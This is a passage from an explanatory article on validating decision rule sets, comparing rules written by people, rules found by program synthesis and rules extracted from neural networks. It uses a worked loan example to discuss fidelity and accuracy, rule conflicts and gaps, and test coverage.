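# Validating decision rules extracted from trained models, compared with rules written by people or produced by program synthesis

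## Where decision rules come from and what each kind must agree with

A decision rule assigns a particular decision to any input that meets certain conditions. A rule set is a group of these rules. Banks use rule sets to grant or refuse credit, hospitals use them to order tests, and tax offices use them to pick returns for inspection. Rule sets are attractive because a reader can trace any decision back to the rule that produced it. But a readable rule can still be wrong, so someone has to gather evidence that it is fit for its use before an organisation relies on it.

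What counts as evidence that a decision rule is valid depends on where the rule came from. People write some rules, and program synthesisers, software that searches for programs meeting stated requirements, find others. Rule extraction derives rules from a trained model, such as a neural network, to describe the model's behaviour or replace it.

A small example makes the difference concrete. A lender records three facts about each applicant: the debt ratio (the share of income that goes on repaying debt), yearly income in thousands, and years in the present job. Its rule set reads:

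- Rule 1: refuse if the debt ratio is at least 0.45.
- Rule 2: approve if the debt ratio is below 0.45 and income is at least 40.
- Rule 3: approve if income is below 40 and the applicant has at least 5 years in the job.

Three lenders could have exactly this text in their files. At the first, a credit committee wrote the rules. The second ran a program synthesiser over its past decisions. The third trained a neural network to predict who would repay, then extracted the rules from the network. Although the copies are identical, a validator has to check each against a different reference, meaning what the rules should agree with.

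### How people write rules and how software finds them

People base rules on what they already consider true or binding, such as a statute, a lending policy or the habits of an experienced specialist. Engineers built early expert systems such as MYCIN, which advised on bacterial infections, by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. The author of such a rule can usually give a reason for it, which helps a validator a good deal but doesn't guarantee that the rule is accurate. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1991) began with rules from molecular biology for recognising two kinds of site in DNA. These rules classified only 50% of the examples correctly in one task and 61% in the other.

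*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) defines program synthesis as automatically finding a program that satisfies the user's intent, expressed as a specification. The specification may be a logical formula that covers every possible input, or just a few examples, each with the desired output. The course text *Introduction to Program Synthesis* adds that the user also limits the form of the program. The second lender might supply its past decisions as examples and allow at most three rules, each of which compares the recorded facts with fixed thresholds. In the simplest version, the synthesiser then tries rule sets of that form, from shortest to longest, and returns the first that agrees with every past decision. More sophisticated methods prune the search, and the same course text notes that language models now help to guide it and let users state what they want less formally.

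*Program synthesis* (2017), a survey by Gulwani and colleagues, describes how a synthesiser can return a program that provably satisfies a complete specification. The difficulty then lies in writing the specification. The survey lists ambiguous user intent among the field's inherent problems, and a file of past decisions is a very ambiguous statement of what a lender wants.

Rule extraction is newer than both hand-written expert systems and program synthesis. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces it to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant published a routine for extracting simple logical rules from a small neural network. Later methods differ mainly in whether they use the model's internal workings.

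*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, a program that extracts rules from a network using only the classes the network assigns to inputs. TREPAN relabels the training examples with the network's outputs, then grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from top to bottom reads as a rule. Few training examples reach the deeper parts of the tree, so they provide little evidence for choosing tests there. TREPAN therefore generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, drawing values from each feature's distribution in the training data, and has the network classify those as well. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test. Because it needs only the model's outputs, the method works on any classifier.

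Towell and Shavlik extract rules from a network's internal weights. A unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and switches on when the sum passes a threshold. In their example, a unit has a threshold of 10.9 and seven incoming links, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. Two heavy links are enough to switch the unit on (12.2), but one heavy link plus all four light ones is not (10.5). The light links therefore never matter, and the unit reduces to the rule "true if at least 2 of A, C and F are true", where A, C and F are the inputs on the heavy links. Their method converts every unit this way, which turns the network into a chain of rules. It depends on units being nearly always fully on or fully off, and they limited it to networks they had built from written rules.

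El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks. Methods that treat the network as a closed box are usually called "pedagogical", those that work unit by unit "decompositional", and mixtures of the two "eclectic". Work on larger models has had narrower aims. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for single internal features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. One such feature becomes active when the word "then" follows an earlier "If". About 100 rules of this type described most of the features well, but the fit worsened in the later layers, and the rules fall far short of covering everything the model does.

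A few networks can be translated exactly into logic because each unit corresponds to a logical formula, so the formula and the network are the same function. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) contrasts this exact translation with older methods, which approximate a network after training and always lose something.

### One text, three references

Rule 1 refuses an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.46, an income of 90 and twelve years in her job. Is the refusal correct?

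At the first lender, the validator reads the lending policy and, if it is unclear, asks the committee what it meant. If the committee meant 0.45 as a hard ceiling, the refusal is correct even if the applicant would have repaid the loan in full. The validator is checking the rule against the committee's intent. The law takes precedence over that intent, because a rule can match it exactly and still be unlawful.

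At the second lender, the validator checks the rules against past decisions. Suppose that staff approved every applicant with a good income and a ratio up to 0.42, refused everyone from 0.48 upwards, and saw nobody in between. A threshold of 0.43 or 0.47 would fit the record as well as 0.45, which the search chose only because it tried that value before the others that fit. The rules agree perfectly with their examples, but the examples don't show whether this applicant should be approved. A formal specification with a ceiling on the ratio would settle her case, though someone would still have to check whether the ceiling was the one the lender wanted.

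At the third lender, the validator runs her details through the network. If the network approves her, Rule 1 misdescribes the network, even if refusing her would be prudent. But if this lender plans to replace the network with the rules, it matters more whether people like her repay. Extracted rules therefore have two references, the source model (the model they came from) and real outcomes. Real outcomes are often unavailable, because a lender can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

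In lending, too, extracted rules may not agree closely with their source model. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) simplified credit classifiers into short, readable rules and measured how similarly each rule and its classifier ranked the same cases, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Across fifteen fitted models on three data sets, agreement ranged from 0.25 to 0.83. A reader could not tell from the rules alone whether their agreement was high or low.

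### Verification and validation

The vocabulary for this work is older than most rule extraction. Preece (1994), in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of North American work on expert systems, describes validation as the evidence users rely on to decide whether a system is reliable. He divides validation tests into verification tests, which return yes or no, and evaluation tests, which return results that a person has to interpret, such as the percentage of test cases the system handled as expected.

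Checking whether any applicant can meet the conditions of Rule 1 and Rule 3 at the same time is verification. It requires only the text of the rules, and the answer is the same for all three lenders. But if the rules match the committee's own judgement on 184 of 200 old files, someone has to decide whether 16 disagreements are tolerable and whether the 200 files included the difficult cases.

How far verification can go depends on how exactly the reference is written down. If it is a formal specification, a proof can cover every input. A neural network is also exact, because it is a mathematical function, and for some networks software can either prove that the rules agree with the network or find an input on which they differ. A policy written in ordinary prose has to be interpreted before anyone can test rules against it. If the reference is future repayments, the rules can only be tested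 on a sample. Preece reports that expert-system projects before 1982 struggled to decide what standard to validate against and what makes an adequate set of test cases, and that researchers were still working on both questions when he wrote.

### Four criteria for extracted rules

For extracted rules the standard criteria come from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, who argued that neural networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Zhou sets out their four criteria as follows:

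- Fidelity is how well the rules mimic the network.
- Accuracy is how well the rules classify new cases.
- Consistency holds if networks from different training sessions yield rules that classify the test cases alike. "Stability" is a clearer name, since logicians also call a rule set consistent when it contains no contradiction.
- Comprehensibility comes down to size: the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. The loan rules have three rules and five conditions.

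Zhou gives the first two a formal definition. Let X be the test set, R(x) the decision of the rules on input x, N(x) the decision of the network, and h(x) the correct decision. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob(R(x) ≠ N(x))

accuracy = 1 − Prob(R(x) ≠ h(x))

with x drawn from X in both cases. Both numbers thus belong to a particular set of inputs, and either can change when the applicants do. Fidelity also presupposes a network. For the committee's rules there is no N(x), and the question does not arise.

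Fidelity is agreement with the network and accuracy is agreement with the correct answers, but the literature regularly confuses them. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the word "fidelity" because authors often use it for agreement with the training data. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses "accuracy" both for the share of cases on which its rules match the network and for performance on the task. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) presents high rule accuracy as a demonstration of high fidelity. In one of its designs, the network is right on 96.3% of cases and the rules on 94%. Given only those figures, fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3%, if the two never err on the same case, to 97.7%, if the rules repeat all the network's errors and add a few. Finding the actual value requires comparing the rules' outputs directly with the network's.

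### Why fidelity and accuracy can pull apart

Zhou's paper arose because he and his colleagues had to decide which of two configurations of their extraction algorithm to prefer. One gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other gave rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy.

To argue that no algorithm can always avoid choosing between fidelity and accuracy, he adds to X an input on which the network is wrong and supposes that the rules can be adjusted for it. Their accuracy falls if they copy the network on that input, and their fidelity falls if they give the correct answer. At 100% fidelity, the rules have exactly the same accuracy as the network. *NN2Rules* (2022), for example, breaks a network down completely into a list of rules, and the full list always agrees with the network and has the same test accuracy.

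The definitions also show how large the conflict can get. Let e be the network's error rate. On the share 1 − e of inputs where the network is right, rules that agree with it score on both measures. On the remaining share e they can score on one at most. Hence

fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2(1 − e) + e = 2 − e

If the third lender's network is wrong about one applicant in ten, the two scores cannot add up to more than 1.9. In percentages the ceiling is 100 plus the network's accuracy, which makes it easy to check against published results. The test-set figures of Craven and Shavlik for TREPAN come out like this:

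| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity | Sum for the tree | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 175.9 | 184.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 173.3 | 190.6 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 183.8 | 194.1 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 186.7 | 192.2 |

All four trees fall short of the ceiling, the promoter tree by more than 17 points, so a better tree could in principle have improved fidelity and accuracy at once. The losses came from ordinary approximation error rather than from the dilemma between the two. Zhou rightly claims only that high fidelity and high accuracy are incompatible in certain situations. A developer cannot blame the dilemma for rules that score poorly on both.

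Extracted rules are sometimes more accurate than the network they came from. Towell and Shavlik found that their rules matched or beat the networks on unseen DNA sequences, and suggested that extraction removes some overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise chance patterns in its training data. When they trained the networks more carefully, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A newer result from *NeuroRule* is more striking because its search rewarded the rules only for matching the network. In one experiment on breast cancer data, Kodavanti and colleagues trained the network on cases from the middle of the range and tested it on extreme ones. The network was right on 75.9% of the extreme cases and the rules on 90.9%. When the same data were divided differently, the network did better, with 98.7% against 93.3% for the rules.

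The first of those results is good news for someone who wants a classifier, but a warning for someone who wants to understand the network. Two classifiers whose accuracies differ by 15 points must disagree on at least 15% of the cases, so the rules' fidelity to the network on extreme cases was at most 85%.

A rule with high fidelity to its model can still perform poorly on the task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in those outputs, but only 67% of the variation in the real costs. A linear formula fitted directly to the real costs accounted for 78%, and the network itself for 87%. The first formula missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part made the network more accurate than a linear formula. The same could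 well happen with rules for loan decisions, though the percentages do not carry over because they describe formulas for a numerical quantity, not if-then rules.

### When the same rules serve both goals

Zhou resolves this by separating two goals that he thinks researchers had confused. The goal of rule extraction *using* neural networks is an accurate and readable classifier, and the network is only a tool for getting one. Fidelity is irrelevant to that goal, so he drops it and keeps accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. The goal of rule extraction *for* neural networks is to understand how the network works, so he drops accuracy instead. He even considers it undesirable for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because such rules can't show how the network actually works.

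This is sound advice on what to optimise, but it is hard to apply when one rule set does both jobs. Suppose the third lender's network decides online applications, and the lender quotes the extracted rules in its refusal letters. Its branch staff also apply those rules by hand to people who walk in. The lender needs fidelity for the letters, because a refused applicant should get the rule that the network in effect applied to her, and accuracy for the branch decisions. Under Zhou's scheme, it would have to drop both criteria or neither.

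Dropping fidelity is easier to defend for the branches, because it hardly matters whether the rules resemble the network if nobody there consults it. But the lender may already have spent months testing the network for losses and unfair treatment, and those tests cover the rules only as far as the rules and the network agree. With a fidelity of 0.94, six applicants in every hundred get a decision that the earlier tests never examined. If the lender repeats the tests on the rules themselves, Zhou is right that fidelity no longer matters. However, the repeat tests lack outcomes for refused applicants. For those people, the network's prediction may be the only reference available, and it is a poor one because the network learned from the same incomplete records.

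Measuring the rules' accuracy is useful even for the letters, although rules can faithfully describe a bad network. First, a large difference in accuracy between the rules and the network proves that fidelity is low, as in the breast cancer case, and a developer usually has both figures already. Second, an applicant who learns that five years in a job would have secured her loan will take this as a fact about credit risk, when it may be a fact about one network. The lender can use the rules' accuracy to judge how badly that reading would mislead the applicant.

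Later work keeps Zhou's distinction but does not always follow his prescription. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, link fidelity to the goal of understanding a model and accuracy to the goal of replacing it, much as Zhou does. They note that earlier papers on tree ensembles (models that combine the outputs of many decision trees) reported predictive performance but neglected every form of fidelity, and they measure both for their own method. They also note that rules can match a model's outputs without following its reasoning, which counting matching decisions will not detect.

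Zhou seems right that a developer cannot fully pursue both criteria, but wrong to infer that a validator may leave one unmeasured. A lender that uses the rules for both letters and branch decisions learns most from cases where the rules and the network disagree, which are mainly of two kinds. When the network is right and the rules are wrong, changing the rules to match the network serves both purposes. When the rules are right and the network is wrong, the same change would make the letters more truthful but the branch decisions worse. The lender can then correct the network, keep two rule sets, or accept the loss on one side, but to choose sensibly it needs to know how many applicants fall into this second group.

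## Checking the rules for conflicts, gaps and redundancy

A validator can find some faults from the text of the rules alone, without opening a policy file or running a network. If one rule approves an applicant and another refuses her, at least one of them is wrong about her, whatever reference the rules are checked against. The lender's best response to such a fault depends on where its rules came from.

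### Four kinds of anomaly

In 1982 researchers at Stanford wrote a rule checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised on cancer treatment. Preece describes it as probably the first tool of its kind. It searched for patterns that are suspicious in any field, so it needed no medical knowledge. He calls such patterns anomalies and defines four types:

- Redundancy: removing a rule never changes the final conclusions. Given "a professor has a PhD" and "anyone with a PhD is a graduate", the rule "a professor is a graduate" adds nothing.
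- Ambivalence, or conflict: some possible input leads to conclusions that cannot hold together. One rule makes every teaching assistant a member of staff, and another makes every enrolled teaching assistant a student. If nobody can be both, the rules conflict.
- Circularity: rules can feed one another in a loop, as with "anyone with a degree is a graduate" and "any graduate has a degree".
- Deficiency, or a gap: for some possible input, the rules should give a conclusion but give none. Suppose one rule concludes R from P, and another concludes not-R when P is false and Q is true. Nothing follows when both are false.

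A checker relies on experts to list the combinations of facts that cannot occur, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant, and the conclusions that exclude each other. Until someone declares that staff cannot be students, the checker will find nothing wrong with the teaching-assistant rules. A mistaken declaration can also hide a real conflict.

A conflict can also stay hidden while a system is in daily use. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, point out that "if p then q" and "if p then not q" cause no trouble until someone enters a case where p is true. A checker therefore has to consider every legitimate input, including those that have never come up.

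### The loan rules, region by region

This is easy to do by hand for the loan rules. Each of the three facts has a single threshold, and applicants on the same side of all three thresholds meet the same conditions, so all possible applicants fall into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 regions.

| Debt ratio | Income | Years in job | Rules that apply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or more | 40 or more | 5 or more | 1 | refuse |
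| 0.45 or more | 40 or more | under 5 | 1 | refuse |
| 0.45 or more | under 40 | 5 or more | 1 and 3 | conflict |
| 0.45 or more | under 40 | under 5 | 1 | refuse |
| under 0.45 | 40 or more | 5 or more | 2 | approve |
| under 0.45 | 40 or more | under 5 | 2 | approve |
| under 0.45 | under 40 | 5 or more | 3 | approve |
| under 0.45 | under 40 | under 5 | none | gap |

An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.50, an income of 30 and eight years in her job meets the conditions of both Rule 1, which refuses her, and Rule 3, which approves her. If her debt ratio were 0.30 and she had been in the job for two years, no rule would apply. The conflict and the gap are easy to miss, even in a set this small. No rule is redundant, since each is the only one that applies to some possible applicants, and there is no circularity, since no rule uses another's conclusion.

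Whether Rules 1 and 3 conflict depends on how the lender's software runs them. Many businesses store rules as decision tables, with one rule per row, in a standard format called Decision Model and Notation (DMN). Each table has a "hit policy" for inputs that match several rows. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) explains that "unique" forbids such inputs, "any" permits them if the matching rows agree, and "first" applies the topmost matching row. Under "first", Rule 1 refuses the applicant and the conflict disappears, but the order of the rows has then settled a question of lending policy, possibly without anyone noticing. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) describes a similar danger in redundant rules that rely on order. It argues that tools should report these rules even when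 they are intentional, because other software may run them in a different order.

Suppose each lender consults its own reference and concludes that it should refuse applicants in both problem regions. It can repair the set by adding a condition to Rule 3 and writing a fourth rule:

- Rule 1: refuse if the debt ratio is at least 0.45.
- Rule 2: approve if the debt ratio is below 0.45 and income is at least 40.
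- Rule 3: approve if the debt ratio is below 0.45, income is below 40 and the applicant has at least 5 years in the job.
- Rule 4: refuse if the debt ratio is below 0.45, income is below 40 and the applicant has under 5 years in the job.

Exactly one rule now applies to each applicant, but the set has grown from five conditions to nine, two of which are unnecessary. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call a condition redundant if dropping it leaves the decisions unchanged. One way to find such a condition is to reverse it and check whether other rules with the same outcome already cover the resulting cases. Reversing "income is below 40" in Rule 3 gives applicants with a low debt ratio, a high income and a long time in the job, and Rule 2 already approves them. The debt-ratio condition in Rule 4 is also redundant, because Rule 1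 refuses everyone above the threshold.

Dropping both conditions would shorten the rules, but some applicants would then match two rules that agree, which is allowed under "any" but not under "unique". The lenders keep the longer version so that only one rule produces each decision. They should take care when quoting it, though, because a refusal letter that copied Rule 4 word for word would give a debt ratio below 0.45 as one of the reasons for refusal.

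### A sweep through a decision table

Listing regions soon becomes impractical. With ten facts and five ranges for each, there would be nearly ten million. Calvanese and colleagues avoid the list by treating each rule as a box in a space with one axis per fact. Two rules overlap if their boxes share a point, and a rule is missing wherever the space is empty. Their algorithm sweeps along one axis at a time. On the original three loan rules, the search for overlaps goes like this:

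1. Sort the points on the debt-ratio axis where a rule's range starts or ends. Rules 2 and 3 start at 0. Rule 2 ends at 0.45, just where Rule 1 starts, and Rules 1 and 3 run to the end of the scale.
2. Move along these points and keep a list of active rules. Add a rule when its range starts. When a range ends, compare all the active rules on the next axis, then remove the one that ended.
3. At 0.45, Rule 2 ends while Rules 2 and 3 are active, so compare those two on income. Rule 3 ends at 40, where Rule 2 starts, so they do not overlap. Remove Rule 2.
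4. Rule 1 starts and joins Rule 3 on the list. At the end of the scale, compare them on income, where they share everything below 40, and then on years in the job, where they share everything from 5 upwards. No axis is left, so report Rules 1 and 3 as overlapping.

The algorithm looks for missing rules in the intervals between neighbouring points. For debt ratios from 0 to 0.45, only Rules 2 and 3 are active. Of these, only Rule 3 covers incomes below 40, and it requires at least five years in the job, so the algorithm records a gap for anything under five years. It merges neighbouring gaps that match on all other axes to keep its output short.

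For their tests, Calvanese and colleagues used data on 235,629 loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending marketplace. They trained decision trees to predict each loan's credit grade and turned every path through a tree into a rule. This gave them nine tables, each with roughly 500 to 1,500 rules and three, five or seven input columns. Tables made from trees have no overlaps or gaps, so the researchers added some. They widened one condition in each of 10% of the rules to create overlaps, then narrowed conditions in the same way to create gaps.

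Finding the overlaps took 0.2 to 31 seconds per table, and finding the gaps took 0.16 to 18 seconds. On the largest seven-column table, the algorithm found 371 sets of overlapping rules and 518 gaps. The researchers also imitated the output of Signavio, a commercial editor that lists every subset of an overlapping group separately. This produced 62,217 overlaps and 43,552 gaps for the same table, too many for anyone to read. These are good results for speed and readability, but the faults were random and artificial, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a real lender's table contains a conflict that matters.

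### What checking cost and what it found

Expert systems are harder to check than a single decision table because one rule's conclusion can be another rule's condition, so a conflict may appear only after several steps. KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg wrote at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, traces each conclusion back to the smallest sets of inputs that produce it. It then combines the sets for incompatible conclusions and reports a potential contradiction if the combination could occur. In the original loan rules, a high debt ratio is enough for refusal, and a low income with long employment is enough for approval. One applicant can have all three, so KB-Reducer would report a potential contradiction. The ONCOCIN checker would have missed it because, according to Preece and colleagues, it compared two rules for conflict only if the conditions of one included those of the other.

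Checking this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. KB-Reducer needed 10 hours of processor time to check 570 rules, and generated 35,000 input sets. In the worst case the number of sets is 3ⁿ for n inputs, because a set can require each input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. Preece reports that Boeing later used the tool on seven of its own systems and found a variety of faults. None of the systems came near the worst case, but the tool still needed a great deal of computation.

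COVER, a tool that Concordia University in Montreal developed with Bell Canada, lets users run the fastest checks first. These integrity checks look for faults such as a misspelt conclusion that no other rule uses, or a condition that no permitted value can satisfy. In the loan rules, "income is at least 40,000" would be such a condition, because the lender records income in thousands. Integrity checks take time proportional to the number of rules. Comparing rules in pairs takes time proportional to the square of that number, and following chains of rules can take exponential time. Preece and colleagues put the integrity checks at a few minutes and the chain checks at several hours on workstations of the time.

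COVER found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services, and the integrity checks found the largest share of them. A validator with little time should therefore check spelling, units and permitted values before looking for subtle contradictions.

COVER also made the search for gaps practical. The ONCOCIN checker went through every combination of values. For one system with 49 inputs of three values each, that would have meant 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³, combinations. COVER generated only about 11,000 because it combined inputs only if existing rules connected them, and it tried the smallest combinations first. These shortcuts make its findings less precise. If it treated the original loan rules like the worked example in the 1992 paper, it would report "under 5 years in the job" as uncovered, since no rule mentions that range. The lender would still have to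 work out that only low earners with low debt ratios lack a decision. COVER may also miss a gap involving two facts that the rules' author never thought to connect.

Not every anomaly is a fault. Developers sometimes add a redundant rule to make the system faster, and a circular pair can be useful if the software detects loops and users can enter each of the two facts directly. But a redundant rule may also be a sign that an intended rule is missing, so someone has to find out why it is there before removing it. Suppose the lender's file also contained "refuse if the debt ratio is at least 0.45 and the applicant has under 2 years in the job". Rule 1 makes this rule redundant, and a developer might delete it to tidy up. If whoever wrote the rule meant to type 0.35, the lender would lose the only trace of a stricter limit for new employees.

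### Solvers and learned rules

Several newer tools search with a solver, a program that determines whether anything can satisfy a given logical formula. To check whether two rules overlap, Siala and colleagues combine the conditions of both with known facts about the inputs, such as that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000. If the solver finds a solution, the rules overlap, and the solution is an example of an applicant who matches both. Checking the rules pair by pair shows which ones overlap, which largely answers an earlier objection by Calvanese and colleagues that general solvers return only yes or no and cannot by themselves identify the overlapping rules. The sweep's report is still shorter when several rules all overlap at once, because it lists them as one group instead of pair by pair.

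Siala and colleagues used their method to check rules that standard software had learned from data. In rule sets from Orange, a data-mining package, about half of the pairs of rules with different outcomes could apply to the same input. In rule sets from Boomer, 99% could. Boomer overlaps its rules by design and combines their contributions, but this means a reader cannot explain a decision by pointing to one rule that applied.

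Decision trees had no overlaps but many redundant conditions. Of 196 scikit-learn classification trees, 175 contained at least one redundant condition of the kind found in the repaired Rules 3 and 4, and the other 21 reached the one-hour time limit. About a third of the conditions in the affected trees were redundant. A path used to explain a classification can therefore include conditions that made no difference to it.

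The four anomaly types are still in use. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) splits six rules for ethical decisions into twelve simpler ones, builds a graph of the states they can reach, and searches the graph for all four types. Other recent tools check rules as part of a larger system. *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes* (2025) translates decision tables into logical formulas so that software can verify them together with the business process that uses them. *MANTRA* (2026) checks requirements on the order of actions, for example that a warehouse must check its stock before assigning someone to collect an item. It uses a solver to look for sequences that satisfy the requirements but contradict a model of how the system works, or that fit the model but violate the requirements. It searches only sequences up to a fixed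 length, so it can miss contradictions that appear only in longer ones.

A solver can also show what a repair has changed. *ORSMT* (2026) compares a mathematical model with the program meant to implement it by checking whether either allows anything that the other excludes. A lender could compare the approvals under its old and new rules in the same way. The repair to the loan rules should remove approvals only in the former conflict region and add none.

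### What a finding means for each kind of rule

At the first lender, the conflict may be a policy question that the committee never decided. Rule 1 could reflect a concern about heavy debts and Rule 3 a wish to reward steady employment, and perhaps nobody discussed an applicant with both. A developer who picks one of the rules without asking the committee is making lending policy. The validator should take both the conflict and the gap to the committee.

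The second lender's synthesised rules agree with every past decision, so no past applicant can have fallen into the conflict region or the gap, where the rules give two decisions or none. The record therefore contains no evidence about applicants in either region, and the lender needs a new decision about them from someone with the authority to make it. If the synthesiser had searched for programs of the form "if this, refuse; otherwise, approve", neither fault could have appeared, but the same applicants would have received a decision based on just as little evidence.

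At the third lender, the network gives each applicant exactly one answer, so extraction must have introduced both faults. The lender can check the network's output for applicants from the two regions, which is far easier than proving that the rules and the network agree everywhere. If the network approves some of these applicants and refuses others, the rules need another threshold.

The third lender cannot have copied its original rules from a complete decision tree. Every applicant follows exactly one path through a tree, so a full set of paths has no conflicts or gaps. Finding no faults in such rules shows little more than that they were copied correctly. Faults can appear when a developer drops conditions to shorten the paths or merges rules from several extractions. Siala and colleagues found conflicts among rules from Anchor, a method that produces a rule to explain an individual model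 decision. A collection of these rules can also have gaps, because it may not cover applicants whose decisions nobody used Anchor to explain.

Passing these checks doesn't show that rules are right, wherever they came from. Each of the eight loan regions can have either decision, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in the table, and any of them can be written as rules without a conflict or a gap. The checks don't show which of the 256 the committee intended, which matches the network's decisions or which would lose the least money. They also can't detect a threshold of 0.45 that should have been 0.40, or a relevant fact about applicants that the rules omit. Swapping "approve" and "refuse" throughout the repaired rules would make the lender refuse everyone it meant to accept, but it wouldn't create any conflicts or gaps.

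## Validating rules written by people

The first lender's validator needs evidence from outside the rules' text to find out whether the rules match what the committee intended. The validator first traces every rule to its authority, the document or person that determines what the rule should do. Someone then writes test cases with the correct answers before anyone runs the rules, and the validator measures how much of the rule set those tests exercise. Finally, independent experts judge the results.

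### Tracing rules to their authority

For the repaired loan rules, a tracing record might look like this:

| Part of the rules | Authority | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0.45 | Lending policy, clause 4 | The policy refuses ratios "above 45%", but Rule 1 also refuses exactly 0.45 |
| Income of at least 40 | Lending policy, clause 5 | Same figure, but the policy does not say whether overtime counts |
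| At least 5 years in the job | Committee minutes | Agrees |
| Rule 4 | Committee's decision on the gap | Agrees |

The first two rows go back to the committee. Suppose it confirms Rule 1, corrects the policy and decides that overtime counts. Testing could not have settled either question, because a tester would have had to guess the right answer for an applicant at exactly 0.45.

Tracing should also run from the policy to the rules. Suppose clause 7 sends recently bereaved applicants to a manager. The four rules leave that out, and a reviewer who reads only the rules won't discover the omission. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated an unlawful Australian programme for recovering welfare debts. To guard against this kind of omission, it recommended that agencies document whom they intend to exclude from a compliance process and, unless there is a technical obstacle,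 write the exclusion into the technical specification.

Some rules rest on a specialist's experience and cannot be traced to a clause. For these, the Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995), a draft handbook for American road engineers, includes a true-or-false test. Several experts answer questions about the knowledge behind the rules, and the validator measures how far the experts agree.

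### Condition coverage on Rule 2

Whoever writes the expected answers should work from the policy without looking at the rules. Otherwise they can copy a misreading of the policy from the rules into the tests. They should also write the answers before seeing what the rules output, because it is easy to accept a plausible output as correct.

The lender could test one applicant from each of its eight regions, but testers of larger rule sets need a way to choose cases. Requiring each rule to apply at least once is a weak standard. Suppose Rule 2 should approve applicants with a debt ratio below 0.45 and an income of at least 40, but a programmer left out the income condition. A test applicant with a ratio of 0.30 and an income of 60 would still get the expected approval, so the test would not reveal the error.

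Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical software, would expose the mistake. For each condition in a rule, it demands two tests in which only that condition changes between true and false, and the rule's result changes with it. Three tests are enough for Rule 2:

| Test | Debt ratio | Income | Years in job | Ratio below 0.45? | Income at least 40? | Rule 2 applies? | Expected decision |
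|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 40 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| B | 0.45 | 40 | 2 | no | yes | no | refuse |
| C | 0.44 | 39 | 2 | yes | no | no | refuse |

Tests A and B show that the debt ratio matters, and tests A and C show that income does. Nobody needs to test an applicant who fails both conditions. In general, a rule with n conditions joined by "and" needs n + 1 tests, so 10 conditions need 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

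The applicant in test C needs to have been in her job for under five years, because with eight years Rule 3 would approve her, and the final decision would be the same as in test A whether or not Rule 2 worked. The test values are also deliberately close to the thresholds. Ratios of 0.30 and 0.60 would satisfy MC/DC equally well, but they would miss a ceiling mistyped as 0.40 or 0.50.

Even full test coverage can miss cases that the rules omit, because it measures tests only against the conditions the rules contain. The lender could reach 100% coverage without a test for bereaved applicants.

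### When expert opinion is the reference

When rules stand in for professional judgement, a tester can't look up the expected answer. The Stanford developers of MYCIN, an early expert system for bacterial infections, faced this problem. They ran three formal evaluations, which they describe in *The Problem of Evaluation*.

In the first evaluation of MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists from Stanford reviewed its advice on 15 patients and approved just under 75% of it. The second used ten specialists, half from other institutions, who also approved about 75%. The developers had hoped for 90%, but they couldn't tell whether 75% was poor because nobody had measured how often specialists would approve of one another's advice. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and may have held it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. Some commented that a program could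 not sense how ill a patient was.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues designed the third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), to remove both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, including at least one each of the tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial forms. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the cause. MYCIN, five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received formed a tenth set of prescriptions.

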